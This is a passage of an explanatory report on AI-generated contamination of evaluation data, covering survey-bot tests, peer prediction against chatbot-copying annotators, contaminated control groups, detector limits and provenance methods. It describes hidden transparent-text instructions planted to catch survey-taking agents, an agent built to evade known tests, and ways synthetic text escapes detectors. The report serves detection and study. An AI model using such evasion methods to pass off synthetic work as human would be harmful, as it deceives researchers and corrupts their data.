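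The best measurement so far, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), partly supports the objection. The researchers tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. The most effective tests flagged typing that was too fast, too regular or involved too few keystrokes. Others used instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person doesn't see. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 2.4% who failed in person. The rate was 41% in a sample from Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

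The tests never caught an agent whose designer knew them in advance. The agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would have run it for profit, but this deterrent will weaken if agents become cheaper. The tests may also miss a person who asks a chatbot for some of the answers, which is the more likely problem in paid annotation.

Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents in February 2026, and some refused surveys or identified themselves as AI. Google's Gemini agent refused the survey in all 90 runs. Anthropic's Claude agent refused in all 30 runs where the survey asked for human answers, and it correctly identified itself in 33 of the 35 surveys it completed. Claude filled in the form without producing keyboard or paste events, so a rule that counts pastes would miss it, but a completed form with no keystrokes is itself suspicious.

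### Peer prediction

Keystroke records help little with ratings, because choosing an option takes one click whether or not a chatbot is open in another window. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, work from the answers instead. They extend peer prediction, a way of scoring people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the correct ones. Ordinary peer prediction has an obvious weakness here: annotators who copy the same chatbot agree with each other almost perfectly and score well. The new method credits only the agreement that the chatbot's answer can't explain. It works as follows:

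1. The evaluator has a model label the items, or a sample of them, and groups the items by the model's label.
2. Within a group, the evaluator compares an annotator's answer with another annotator's answer to the same item. Agreement earns a point.
3. The evaluator then compares the first annotator's answer with the other's answer to a different item in the same group. Agreement costs a point.
4. The evaluator averages the results within each group, then across groups in proportion to their size.

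In symbols, with Z for the model's label and k for each value it can take:

score = Σₖ P(Z = k) × [P(agree on same item | Z = k) − P(agree on different items | Z = k)]

Suppose the model calls 100 comments toxic. Two careful annotators each call 60 of them toxic, and agree with each other on 80 of the 100. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of comments. Each annotator's score for this group is the difference, 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. An annotator who copies the model marks all 100 as toxic. The copier's answers match a careful annotator's 60% of the time, whether they are compared on the same comment or on different ones, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and also score zero.

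When a question has more than two options, two answers count as agreeing if they occur on the same item more often than chance would predict. On a five-point scale, for example, a 3 and a 4 might count as agreement.

The method assumes that, after the evaluator allows for the model's label, careful people still agree with each other more than copiers agree with careful people or with other copiers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on real human labels with five models. The assumption generally held when the evaluator and the copiers used the same model, but was less dependable when they used different ones. The method also assumes simple cheating, in which an annotator does some items honestly and copies or guesses the rest. Someone who forms an opinion, checks a chatbot and blends the two could in theory score higher than an honest worker. Ruling that out would require the evaluator's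 model to account for nearly all the correlation among the copiers' answers, which it did not do in the experiments.

The researchers replaced some of the annotators in real datasets with simulated cheats that either copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a genuine annotator scores higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average AUC over many random mixtures of cheats, with the 10th percentile in brackets.

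| Labels | New method | Ordinary peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.84 (0.75) |
| Offensive comments | 0.94 (0.91) | 0.92 (0.88) |
| Toxic comments | 0.91 (0.87) | 0.89 (0.83) |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.85 (0.77) | 0.70 (0.43) |

The improvement is small for the comments and large for the preferences, where the ordinary method sometimes did worse than guessing. These figures are based on the assumption that all the original annotators were honest, which nobody can confirm.

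The method has little advantage when few annotators cheat or when the cheats use many different models, because they then stand out as ordinary outliers. It can fail when models are better than people at the task, because the agreement that remains after accounting for the model may consist of shared human mistakes. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that the method is now unsuitable for many factual tasks. Some honest annotators also scored lower than the average cheat. They presumably include people with unusual tastes, so excluding all low scorers could remove the variety that a preference study is meant to capture.

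### When AI help does no harm

Some researchers don't regard AI help as a fault. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating it with cheating. Of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when they would accept it, only 14 said never. Ten said they would accept it for factual tasks, where a worker with a chatbot may have time to check more sources.

As with GSM8K's arithmetic problems, AI help doesn't harm a label that someone has verified. If nobody checks it, the annotator's chatbot and the model under test may make the same mistake, and the test will score that mistake as correct. An evaluator who accepts unchecked AI labels also has little reason to pay people for them, since running the model directly is cheaper.

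### Baselines, reference solutions and preference ratings

Much capability and safety work makes claims about people, and even a correct answer doesn't support those claims if it came from a model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an automated grader can replace human raters. The grader agrees with careful raters on 70% of comparisons and with ratings copied from a similar model on 95%. If 30% of the "human" ratings are copies, the measured agreement is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 95 = 77.5%, which overstates the grader's agreement with careful raters by 7.5 percentage points. Reference solutions that experts write from a chatbot's draft carry the same risk as the Czech reference.

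Secret AI use in a human baseline moves the human score towards the model's. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI with experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The novices did better on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. An expert who secretly used a language model would probably have raised the baseline, which would mean the experts' real disadvantage was larger than the one measured. On a task where the model is weaker than the experts, secret use could lower the baseline and make the model look closer to expert level.

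### Control groups in trials of AI assistance

An uplift trial measures whether AI helps people with a task, often a dangerous one, by giving the AI to one group and withholding it from a control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "contamination" in another sense, for control participants who obtain the AI anyway. This shrinks the difference between the groups and makes the model seem less dangerous than it is.

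According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, participants can encounter the AI-generated answers now found in search engines and on websites, or use a commercial chatbot at home after the session. Some developers therefore restrict control participants to the kind of online resources available in 2023.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually strict enforcement of a ban on AI use. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The organizers gave the control group laptops, blocked language models on both the devices and the network, and also blocked email and messaging. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. The survey probably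 undercounted AI use, as self-reports did on Prolific. The controls may also have become more tempted to use AI, because by the eighth week they were more convinced that it would have helped them.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues relied more on trust. They told controls not to use language models and to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Their platform logged every call to the models it hosted, but it could not record the use of chatbots on other sites. They considered cheating unlikely because most participants in the written tasks were on-site staff who were paid by the hour and could not earn a bonus. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers need to observe participants directly.

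If a share c of the controls use AI and benefit as much as the AI group does, then

measured difference = (1 − c) × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the controls succeeded at growing cells. Taking these as the true rates, secret AI use would have had the following effects. The last column shows roughly how many times more participants a trial would need to detect the smaller difference equally well.

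| Controls using AI | Measured control success | Measured difference | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.3% | 13.5 points | 1× |
| 5% | 56.0% | 12.8 points | 1.1× |
| 20% | 58.0% | 10.8 points | 1.6× |
| 40% | 60.7% | 8.1 points | 2.8× |

Four of the 76 controls (about 5%) admitted using AI, which would have hidden less than one percentage point of the difference between the groups. Secret AI use also poorly explains the trial's main result, in which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the controls completed the core sequence of tasks, because it would bring the two rates closer together but wouldn't by itself put the controls ahead.

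Strictly enforcing a ban on AI in the control group can cause the opposite error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that participants who know they are being denied AI may become discouraged and try less, which exaggerates the benefit of AI.

When controls use AI, the ratio between the groups' accuracy shrinks faster than the difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls. If a fifth of the controls in such a trial used AI with full benefit, a true ratio of 4.16 would be measured as 4.16 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 4.16), or about 2.5. Under the same assumption, the measured ratio cannot exceed 1/c, where c is the share of controls who used AI, so a result of 4.16 means that fewer than 24% of the controls cheated. A ratio near 1 sets no such limit, so a trial that finds little uplift depends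 much more on good records of what its controls did.

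## What automatic detectors can screen out

A curator who suspects that a collection contains synthetic items usually starts with a detector, because it costs little and needs only the items themselves. Desai and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 documents of about 750 words at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and $376 with Pangram. The best detectors now miss very little ordinary chatbot prose, but they miss much more when a model rewrites a person's text or imitates a particular author. Most published image detectors fail on pictures from current generators.

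### The limit on any detector

Picture a list of every possible text. Each text x has a probability H(x) that a person would write it and a probability M(x) that a model would. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources adds up the differences:

TV = ½ × Σₓ |H(x) − M(x)|

TV is 0 if the model produces every text as often as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both. Suppose the only useful clue were a certain phrase, which people use in 45% of their texts and the model in 55%. TV would then be ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.1.

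Schnell (2026) considers an ideal detector in *Who Wrote This?*, one that knows both sets of probabilities exactly. If half of the texts are human, the detector does best by picking the likelier source each time, which gives an error rate of (1 − TV)/2. In the phrase example, that is 45%, barely better than guessing. No program could do better, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need.

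Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on AUROC, another name for the AUC used above to compare annotators. Here it is the probability that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595 (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005). A curator who can tolerate few false alarms faces a stricter limit, because a detector's recall cannot exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89.

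Sadasivan and colleagues also expected TV to shrink as language models improved. Their evidence came from small networks trained on artificial text and from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they were imitating.

Detectors can still identify ordinary chatbot prose. The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and flags almost no human ones, as Gemini 4 Carbon does in the results below, TV must be at least about 0.97 for those texts. This is probably partly because developers train chatbots to give good answers rather than to reproduce human writing in all its variety. The theorem still applies to any two sources, including one author and a model that imitates that author.

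Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector can sometimes judge several texts together. If the texts are independent and known to come from the same source, a detector with enough of them can identify the source almost perfectly, as long as TV is above zero. In the phrase example, the best guess from one text is right 55% of the time. Counting how many texts contain the phrase gives the right answer about 84% of the time with 100 texts and about 98% with 400. By their formula, the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number.

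If a translation agency or a paid writer supplied 400 items, the curator can judge them together. But the result applies to the supplier as a whole, and the calculation assumes that either a person wrote every item or a model did. If the supplier used a model for a tenth of the items, the combined signal would be much weaker, and even a clear signal wouldn't show which items to remove. Judging items together doesn't help when 400 strangers each contributed one text.

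Both results also assume that human writing comes from a single source with fixed probabilities. Schnell objects that it comes from many sources, since a schoolchild in an exam writes very differently from a scientist using a second language, and that model output varies just as much with the model's version and instructions. A detector that separates one kind of human text from one model's output may fail on another pair, so curators have to measure its accuracy on the kind of material they have.

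### Text detectors in late 2026

The strongest results come from Desai and colleagues, who tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97.3% of the wholly AI-generated texts, with a false-positive rate of 0.01% on English human-written text. Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% and had no false positives. These figures are far better than AI detectors' older reputation suggests.

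Carbon caught only 81.3% of texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. Part of this shortfall comes from the benchmarks' strict rule on light AI editing, described earlier. A curator whose rule permits such editing could keep those texts without harm. But the category also includes texts that a model rewrote completely, which most definitions of "human-written" would exclude.

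The documents averaged 751 words, and most came from public benchmarks that could have been in the models' training data. This possible overlap doesn't seem to explain the results, since accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the benchmarks' fiction. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the paper rates competing general-purpose models as highly as Pangram.

Text that imitates a known author is harder to detect. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published a test of three commercial detectors. The human text consisted of 495 passages by 99 established writers, all from before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages of similar length, half from a plain request on a topic and half in imitation of one of the writers.

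| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed, all kinds | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram did worst on scientific passages by Gemini, missing 16 of 33, for a recall of 52%. With so few passages, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

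The choice of detector can matter even more than the material. *Watching the detectors* (University of Florida, 2026) summarizes a study that the university's researchers presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They took about 6,000 papers submitted to security conferences before ChatGPT, had language models produce versions of them, and ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors. False-positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and miss rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two of the five performed well, but reliability fell sharply after trivial changes to the machine text. The researchers conclude that such tools are unfit for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Desai and colleagues' newer results weaken that conclusion for the best current detectors, but a curator who picks a detector by its popularity could still choose one that is almost useless.

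### New models, short texts and altered texts

A detector can also fail suddenly when a new language model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite each one. Then they trained detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts.

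A detector trained on a model's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on the same company's earlier models, the detector still caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of the 20 later models. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-5 (26.6%) and Meta's Muse-Glimmer (3.8%), which also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Detectors trained on newer models can also miss older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. An evaluation set assembled over several years may contain text from all of these models, and a detector updated for the newest one may miss text from the oldest.

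The 23 specialized detectors, run together, caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on rewrites by all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tried Pangram 3.3.2, which flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. These results are compatible with the 96.7% recall that Desai and colleagues measured, because they tested a newer version on longer documents and their figure covers only texts that AI wrote from scratch. Nakajima and Mizuno's AI abstracts were human work in a model's words. Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026.

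Short texts give any detector less evidence. Shill and Nandi, who tested nine freely available detectors, cut documents to 50 words and kept the thresholds they had set to flag 1% of untouched human text. Fast-DetectGPT's recall fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars barely changed. A curator of chat messages or exam answers therefore can't rely on error rates measured on essays.

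The same researchers examined human text with small alterations, which most earlier studies had applied only to machine text. Invisible characters, which formatting can leave behind, raised one detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 98%. Removing them before screening brought the rate back to 1%. Other alterations, such as replaced words, cannot be undone this way. Human items have often been converted, formatted or corrected before they reach a dataset, so a curator should clean up the characters before screening and measure false positives on text processed the same way.

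A detector's false-positive rate may be higher in practice than on a benchmark. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to flag 1% of benchmark human text, but they flagged more than 1% of web pages from before GPT-3.5. The false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts a curator acts on. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted lower-confidence verdicts. A curator who wants to remove AI-edited text has to use the "mixed" verdicts, and so can't assume the near-zero error rates of "AI" verdicts.

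### Images, audio and video

Image detectors perform much worse than text detectors. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors, without modification, on 126,600 images from 26 generators, nearly all released in 2025 or 2026, and an equal number of real images. The most accurate detector was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most detectors labelled almost every image real, so they raised few false alarms but caught hardly any synthetic images.

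The researchers then retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from the new collection. The table shows three of these detectors and the researchers' own, MAFDNet.

| Detector | Synthetic images caught, as released | Real images flagged, as released | Synthetic images caught, retrained | Real images flagged, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 32.6% | 21.9% | 61.1% | 26.6% |
| AIDE | 0.1% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 13.9% |
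| LTD | 3.7% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 23.6% |
| MAFDNet | – | – | 87.3% | 10.3% |

Retraining helps a lot, but it requires examples from the generators that produced the items being screened. The training and test images came from the same 26 generators, whereas a curator rarely knows which generators to expect. A detector that flags a tenth of real photographs would also remove many authentic items.

Other recent tests gave similar results. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve detectors on 10,000 images from a 2026 competition. Their AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.62, and five were reliably below 0.5, so they tended to rate real images as more suspicious than synthetic ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none detected more than 3.8% of the synthetic images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one detector, B-Free, varied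 widely with the generator. It was 98.9% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator, but 72.1% on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on images from GPT-Image-1.5.

These were mainly research detectors, and commercial ones may do better, as they did on the publicly flagged media in Deepfake-Eval-2024. Even there, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. The audio in that dataset circulated in 2024, so the audio results may not hold for newer voice generators.

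*DF26* (2026) pairs real videos of people speaking with videos of the same kind from seven recent generators. Most of the detectors it tests do well on an older set of deepfakes but worse on this one. Passing a detector is therefore much weaker evidence of authenticity for a picture or recording than for a long English text.

### What remains after filtering

Suppose a curator has 10,000 candidate texts, 1,000 of them synthetic, and deletes everything that a detector flags. At a recall of 97%, 30 synthetic texts remain. At a recall of 52%, the rate for Gemini's imitations of scientists, 480 remain. In both cases, if the false-positive rate is 0.01%, the curator also deletes about one of the 9,000 authentic texts.

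The contamination rate after filtering is

s × (1 − r) / [s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × (1 − f)]

where s is the synthetic share before filtering, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The table adds two other cases from the results above, again with 10,000 candidates of which 10% are synthetic.

| Material and detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Synthetic items left | Authentic items lost | Contamination rate afterwards |
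|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly AI-generated text, Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 0.01% | 30 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Gemini's imitations of scientists, Pangram 3.3.2 | 52% | 0.01% | 480 | 1 | 5.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer's rewritten abstracts, Pangram 3.3.2 | 20.2% | 0.02% | 798 | 2 | 8.1% |
| Images from recent generators, MAFDNet | 87.3% | 10.3% | 127 | 927 | 1.5% |

In the image example, 927 of the 1,800 items the detector flags are real photographs. More than half of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies 88.5% of images correctly in a balanced test. As Schnell explains, the share of correct flags depends on how common synthetic items are. If half of the candidates were synthetic, roughly 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

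A curator sees only the number of flags. The first filter flags 971 texts and the second flags 521, so the weaker filter makes the collection look cleaner. An excellent detector could also flag 521 texts in a collection that is only about 5% synthetic. To tell these two cases apart, or to estimate the total number of synthetic texts from the flags, the curator needs to know the detector's recall on this kind of material.

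A curator can measure a detector's recall by having current models generate items of the same kind, mixing them into the dataset and counting how many the detector catches. Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest repeating this test for each major model release and including older models too. The measured recall is still an optimistic estimate, because the people who submitted synthetic items may have used models or instructions that the curator didn't think of.

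Whether the remaining synthetic items matter depends on what the test is meant to measure. Thirty in 9,029 will hardly change the results of a reading comprehension test with verified answers. But they would ruin a test meant to verify a detector's false-positive rate of 0.01%, because a perfect detector would flag all thirty items mislabeled as human, giving it a measured rate of 0.33%.

### Testing detectors on a set that a detector cleaned

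The problem gets worse when the detector that cleaned the set is also tested on it. The filter with 52% recall left 9,479 texts labeled human, 480 of them synthetic. The detector used as the filter flagged none of these texts, so if it gives the same results again, its measured false-positive rate will be zero. A perfect detector would flag the 480 synthetic texts and get a measured false-positive rate of 5.1%, so the test would rank it below the detector that missed them.

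Detectors that resemble the cleaning detector get some of the same advantage, because they tend to miss the same items. If the curator also keeps only items that the cleaning detector flags in the synthetic half of the test, that detector's measured recall will be 100%. The test then measures only how closely other detectors agree with it.

Circular labels are hard to avoid with new material. Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models on recent news articles, using Pangram's verdicts as the standard, and the models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles. This is good evidence that the models still behave like Pangram on new text, but it can't show how often Pangram is wrong. Some of the audio labels in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are circular in the same way because they depend on commercial detectors.

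Checking one detector with another helps less than it might seem, because both may miss the same texts. If two detectors each miss 3% of synthetic texts, the share that escapes both is 0.09% when their mistakes are unrelated and 3% when they miss the same texts. In Epoch AI's test, all three commercial detectors had the most trouble with scientific writing. When Desai and colleagues asked different models to explain their verdicts, the models largely cited the same evidence. Detectors' mistakes are therefore probably related, which would put the true share between those two figures. To check detectors independently, a curator needs labels based on evidence other than the items' content.

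### What filtering removes along with synthetic items

A filter also changes the authentic part of a collection, because its mistakes aren't random. It deletes the authentic items that most resemble a model's output and leaves the synthetic items that most resemble human work. If the collection is used to test detectors, the hard authentic cases will be missing. Suppose several similar detectors wrongly flag the same 1% of human texts. After one of them has filtered the collection, the others will show no false positives on the human texts that remain, but in use they will still flag 1% of human texts.

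In other tests, the loss may fall on particular groups of people. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. If such writers wrote 2,000 of the 10,000 essays in a collection, a filter with that error rate would delete 1,226 of theirs. If it also deleted 1% of the other essays, non-native speakers' share of the collection would fall from 20% to about 9%. An automated essay grader could then score well on the test while grading these writers badly.

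That result is old, and the bias need not be permanent. Schnell also describes a team that built detectors for one standardized essay exam and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Desai and colleagues' human documents included 657 essays by English learners, and Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one English document in their whole trusted set. With the best text detectors, learners' essays now seem to be wrongly deleted only rarely.

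Many detectors in use are worse than that. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional language editing. Editing made documents score as less AI-like on some detectors and more AI-like on others, and the shift was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. A filter built on one of these seven would favor or penalize authors who could afford an editor, depending on the detector. Genre can also bias a filter. Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction in Epoch AI's test but only 1% of the blogs and scientific writing, so using it to clean a mixed collection would remove mainly stories.

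In recent material, detector bias is hard to tell from real differences in AI use. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of academic abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, with far higher rates outside science and engineering. Authors in those other fields may use AI more, or the detectors may misjudge their style. Either way, deleting the flagged abstracts would shift the collection towards science and engineering, but it would make the labels more accurate only if the higher rates reflect real AI use.

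Detectors can also miss more items in some fields than in others. Across all 23 models in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, Pangram missed 45.2% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. If both fields began with the same share of rewritten abstracts, filtering would leave more of them in the health sciences. A comparison of the two fields could then reflect the difference in miss rates as much as any difference between the researchers.

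A curator can limit this damage by setting flagged items aside instead of deleting them. The evaluator can then score a system with and without them, and check whether the flags fall mainly on one genre, field or group of writers. If the score hardly changes, keeping or removing the flagged items doesn't matter much for that system. If it changes a lot, someone needs to find out where those items came from.

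## Establishing origin when an item is created

Origin is easiest to establish when an item is created. Years later, a curator may have only the item itself, and its content may not show where it came from. Three kinds of evidence don't depend on content: a dated copy from before capable generators existed, a witness to the item's creation, and a digital signature from the camera.

### Copies from before the generators

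Web archives record the date on which they save each copy of a page. This date is better evidence of when a passage existed than a date printed on the page, which the page's owner can change at any time. A passage in a copy saved in 2021 existed by then, but to conclude that a person wrote it, a curator also has to assume that no program of that time could have.

Epoch AI relied on this reasoning for the 495 human passages in its detector test. A coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs programs) chose authors with plenty of freely available work and copied passages of about 500 words. The blog posts and fiction came from copies that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had saved before 2022. The scientific writing came from papers on a preprint server. The agent then checked each passage's publication date and measured how many words it shared with the source. Epoch AI kept only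 authors who had at least five passages that met these checks.

The word check matters because a language model can alter a passage while copying it, which would make the "human" text partly model-written. The same agent copied and checked the text, so anyone who reuses the procedure should repeat the comparison with an ordinary program.

Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFake*, made a similar choice for images. They had collected posts from X, Reddit and Bluesky around the 2025 Canadian federal election, but decided that social media could not provide reliable labels for a large dataset. They took their three million real images from LAION-400M, a collection of web images that mostly date from 2014 to 2021, before diffusion models, the technology behind many current image generators, became publicly available in 2022. They acknowledge that some of the images may still be synthetic.

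An old date is useful only if it belongs to the exact item. Desai and colleagues excluded web snippets that dated from before 2022 but had newer, AI-written summaries. Image collections can have the same weakness. Livernoche and colleagues released most of their real images as web addresses, and a site's owner can replace the file at an address. Unless someone recorded the original file's hash, a later user can't tell whether the download is the same picture.

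A date inside the text is even weaker evidence of origin, because a model that rewrites a document from 2015 may keep its dates. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date before 2022. When it used this argument on documents that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

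The assumption about what programs could do at the time also fails for some material. Machine translation was good enough to deceive WMT's organizers in 2020, and software for swapping faces in videos existed by then. Desai and colleagues excluded 2,002 of the 11,689 documents labeled human (17%) because they suspected machine translation. Most of the 2,002 may be genuine, but the researchers had no reliable way to tell which. An English essay from 2015 is therefore much safer to label human than a web page from the same year in a language that site owners often translate into by machine.

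Old public items may also have leaked into training data. Epoch AI's passages come from well-known authors, so current models have probably seen many of them. A private archive avoids this problem. In another experiment, Desai and colleagues used 15,000 unpublished reviews that researchers wrote in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. These reviews predate ChatGPT, and models are unlikely to have trained on them. Few evaluators have access to such a collection, though, and the reviewers expected their reviews to stay confidential.

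An archive cannot show how people write or take pictures now. Livernoche and colleagues also tested their detector on 1,057 real images and 163 deepfakes from the election posts. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of these recent real images, compared with 0.5% of the older ones, and its recall fell from 98.8% to 86.5%. Wrong labels may explain part of the difference, because the researchers judged which recent images were real from clues such as credits, camera metadata and other photographs of the same event. They discarded images without such evidence. Still, a test on the archive alone would have predicted only about a fifth of the false alarm rate measured on the recent images.

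### Watching someone make the item

An evaluator who needs current material of known origin can have someone watch people make it. Writers can receive a topic on the spot and write on laptops without internet access while a supervisor watches and software records the screen. Speakers can record in a laboratory. A curator can commission a photographer and send an observer, or at least ask for the unedited files and rejected shots. The record should include the supervisor's name, the date and place, the equipment, and the rules on outside help.

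Such a record can support labels that nobody could assign by looking. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) studied recaptures, which are photographs or videos of a picture on a screen or another surface. They recorded 122 test scenes themselves, 44 ordinary and 78 recaptured, so they knew which was which. In a separate test, they showed 43 people eight original photographs and eight recaptured from a large, high-quality television. The participants knew some were recaptures but were right only 50.15% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

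A witness can vouch only for what happened during the session. A writer could memorize a chatbot's draft beforehand, so the topic should be kept secret until the session starts. A supervisor can also overlook a phone. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a few control participants admitted using AI despite a strict ban. The witness must be independent too. If a translation agency supervises its own staff, the curator is trusting the agency, as WMT did.

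High cost keeps witnessed sets small. The 50 stories that Rajendhran and colleagues collected in person are the only examples of human prose with AI ideas among the 36,427 documents that Desai and colleagues scored. A small set says little about rare errors. If a detector flags none of n independent human texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as (at 95% confidence)

upper limit ≈ 3/n

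The limit is 6% with 50 texts. It is 0.6% with Epoch AI's 495 passages, or somewhat more, because five passages by one author are not fully independent. It is 0.03% with the 9,687 older documents that Desai and colleagues trusted. To show that a detector flags fewer than one human text in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 witnessed texts with no false alarms. If each text cost $40 in pay and supervision, the set would cost $120,000.

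People may also write differently when someone is watching. A writer with an assigned topic, 90 minutes and no reference material probably won't produce what they would have posted online, and a speaker in a booth won't have to talk over traffic. The people who agree to take part are often unusual too. A detector that does well on stories that computer scientists wrote for Rajendhran and colleagues might do worse on stories by a teenager.

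Recordings of the sessions contain faces, voices and unfinished drafts, so participants need to know who will see them. Removing names from the published texts may not be enough to keep participants anonymous. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active Reddit users, and it named the account behind 69% of the comments. People who have published little are safer, since Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers.

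### How a camera signs a photograph

A camera can supply some of the same evidence without a witness by signing each picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with more than 300 participants. Its signed record is called a manifest or Content Credential. C2PA (2025) and the C2PA specification describe the process, which runs as follows for a photograph:

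1. The camera holds a private key and a certificate for the matching public key. A certificate authority, an organization that vouches for keys, issues the certificate after examining the product's security.
2. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera writes assertions, which are statements about the file. Two are compulsory. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the manifest to the picture, usually with a hash.
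3. The camera lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the camera stores inside the picture file or beside it.
4. A time-stamping service confirms that the picture and manifest existed at a certain time. A camera that is offline can get this confirmation later, provided its certificate has not expired.
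5. If someone edits the picture in compatible software, the software signs a new manifest and includes the earlier version as an "ingredient". A prompt given to an image generator can also be an ingredient.
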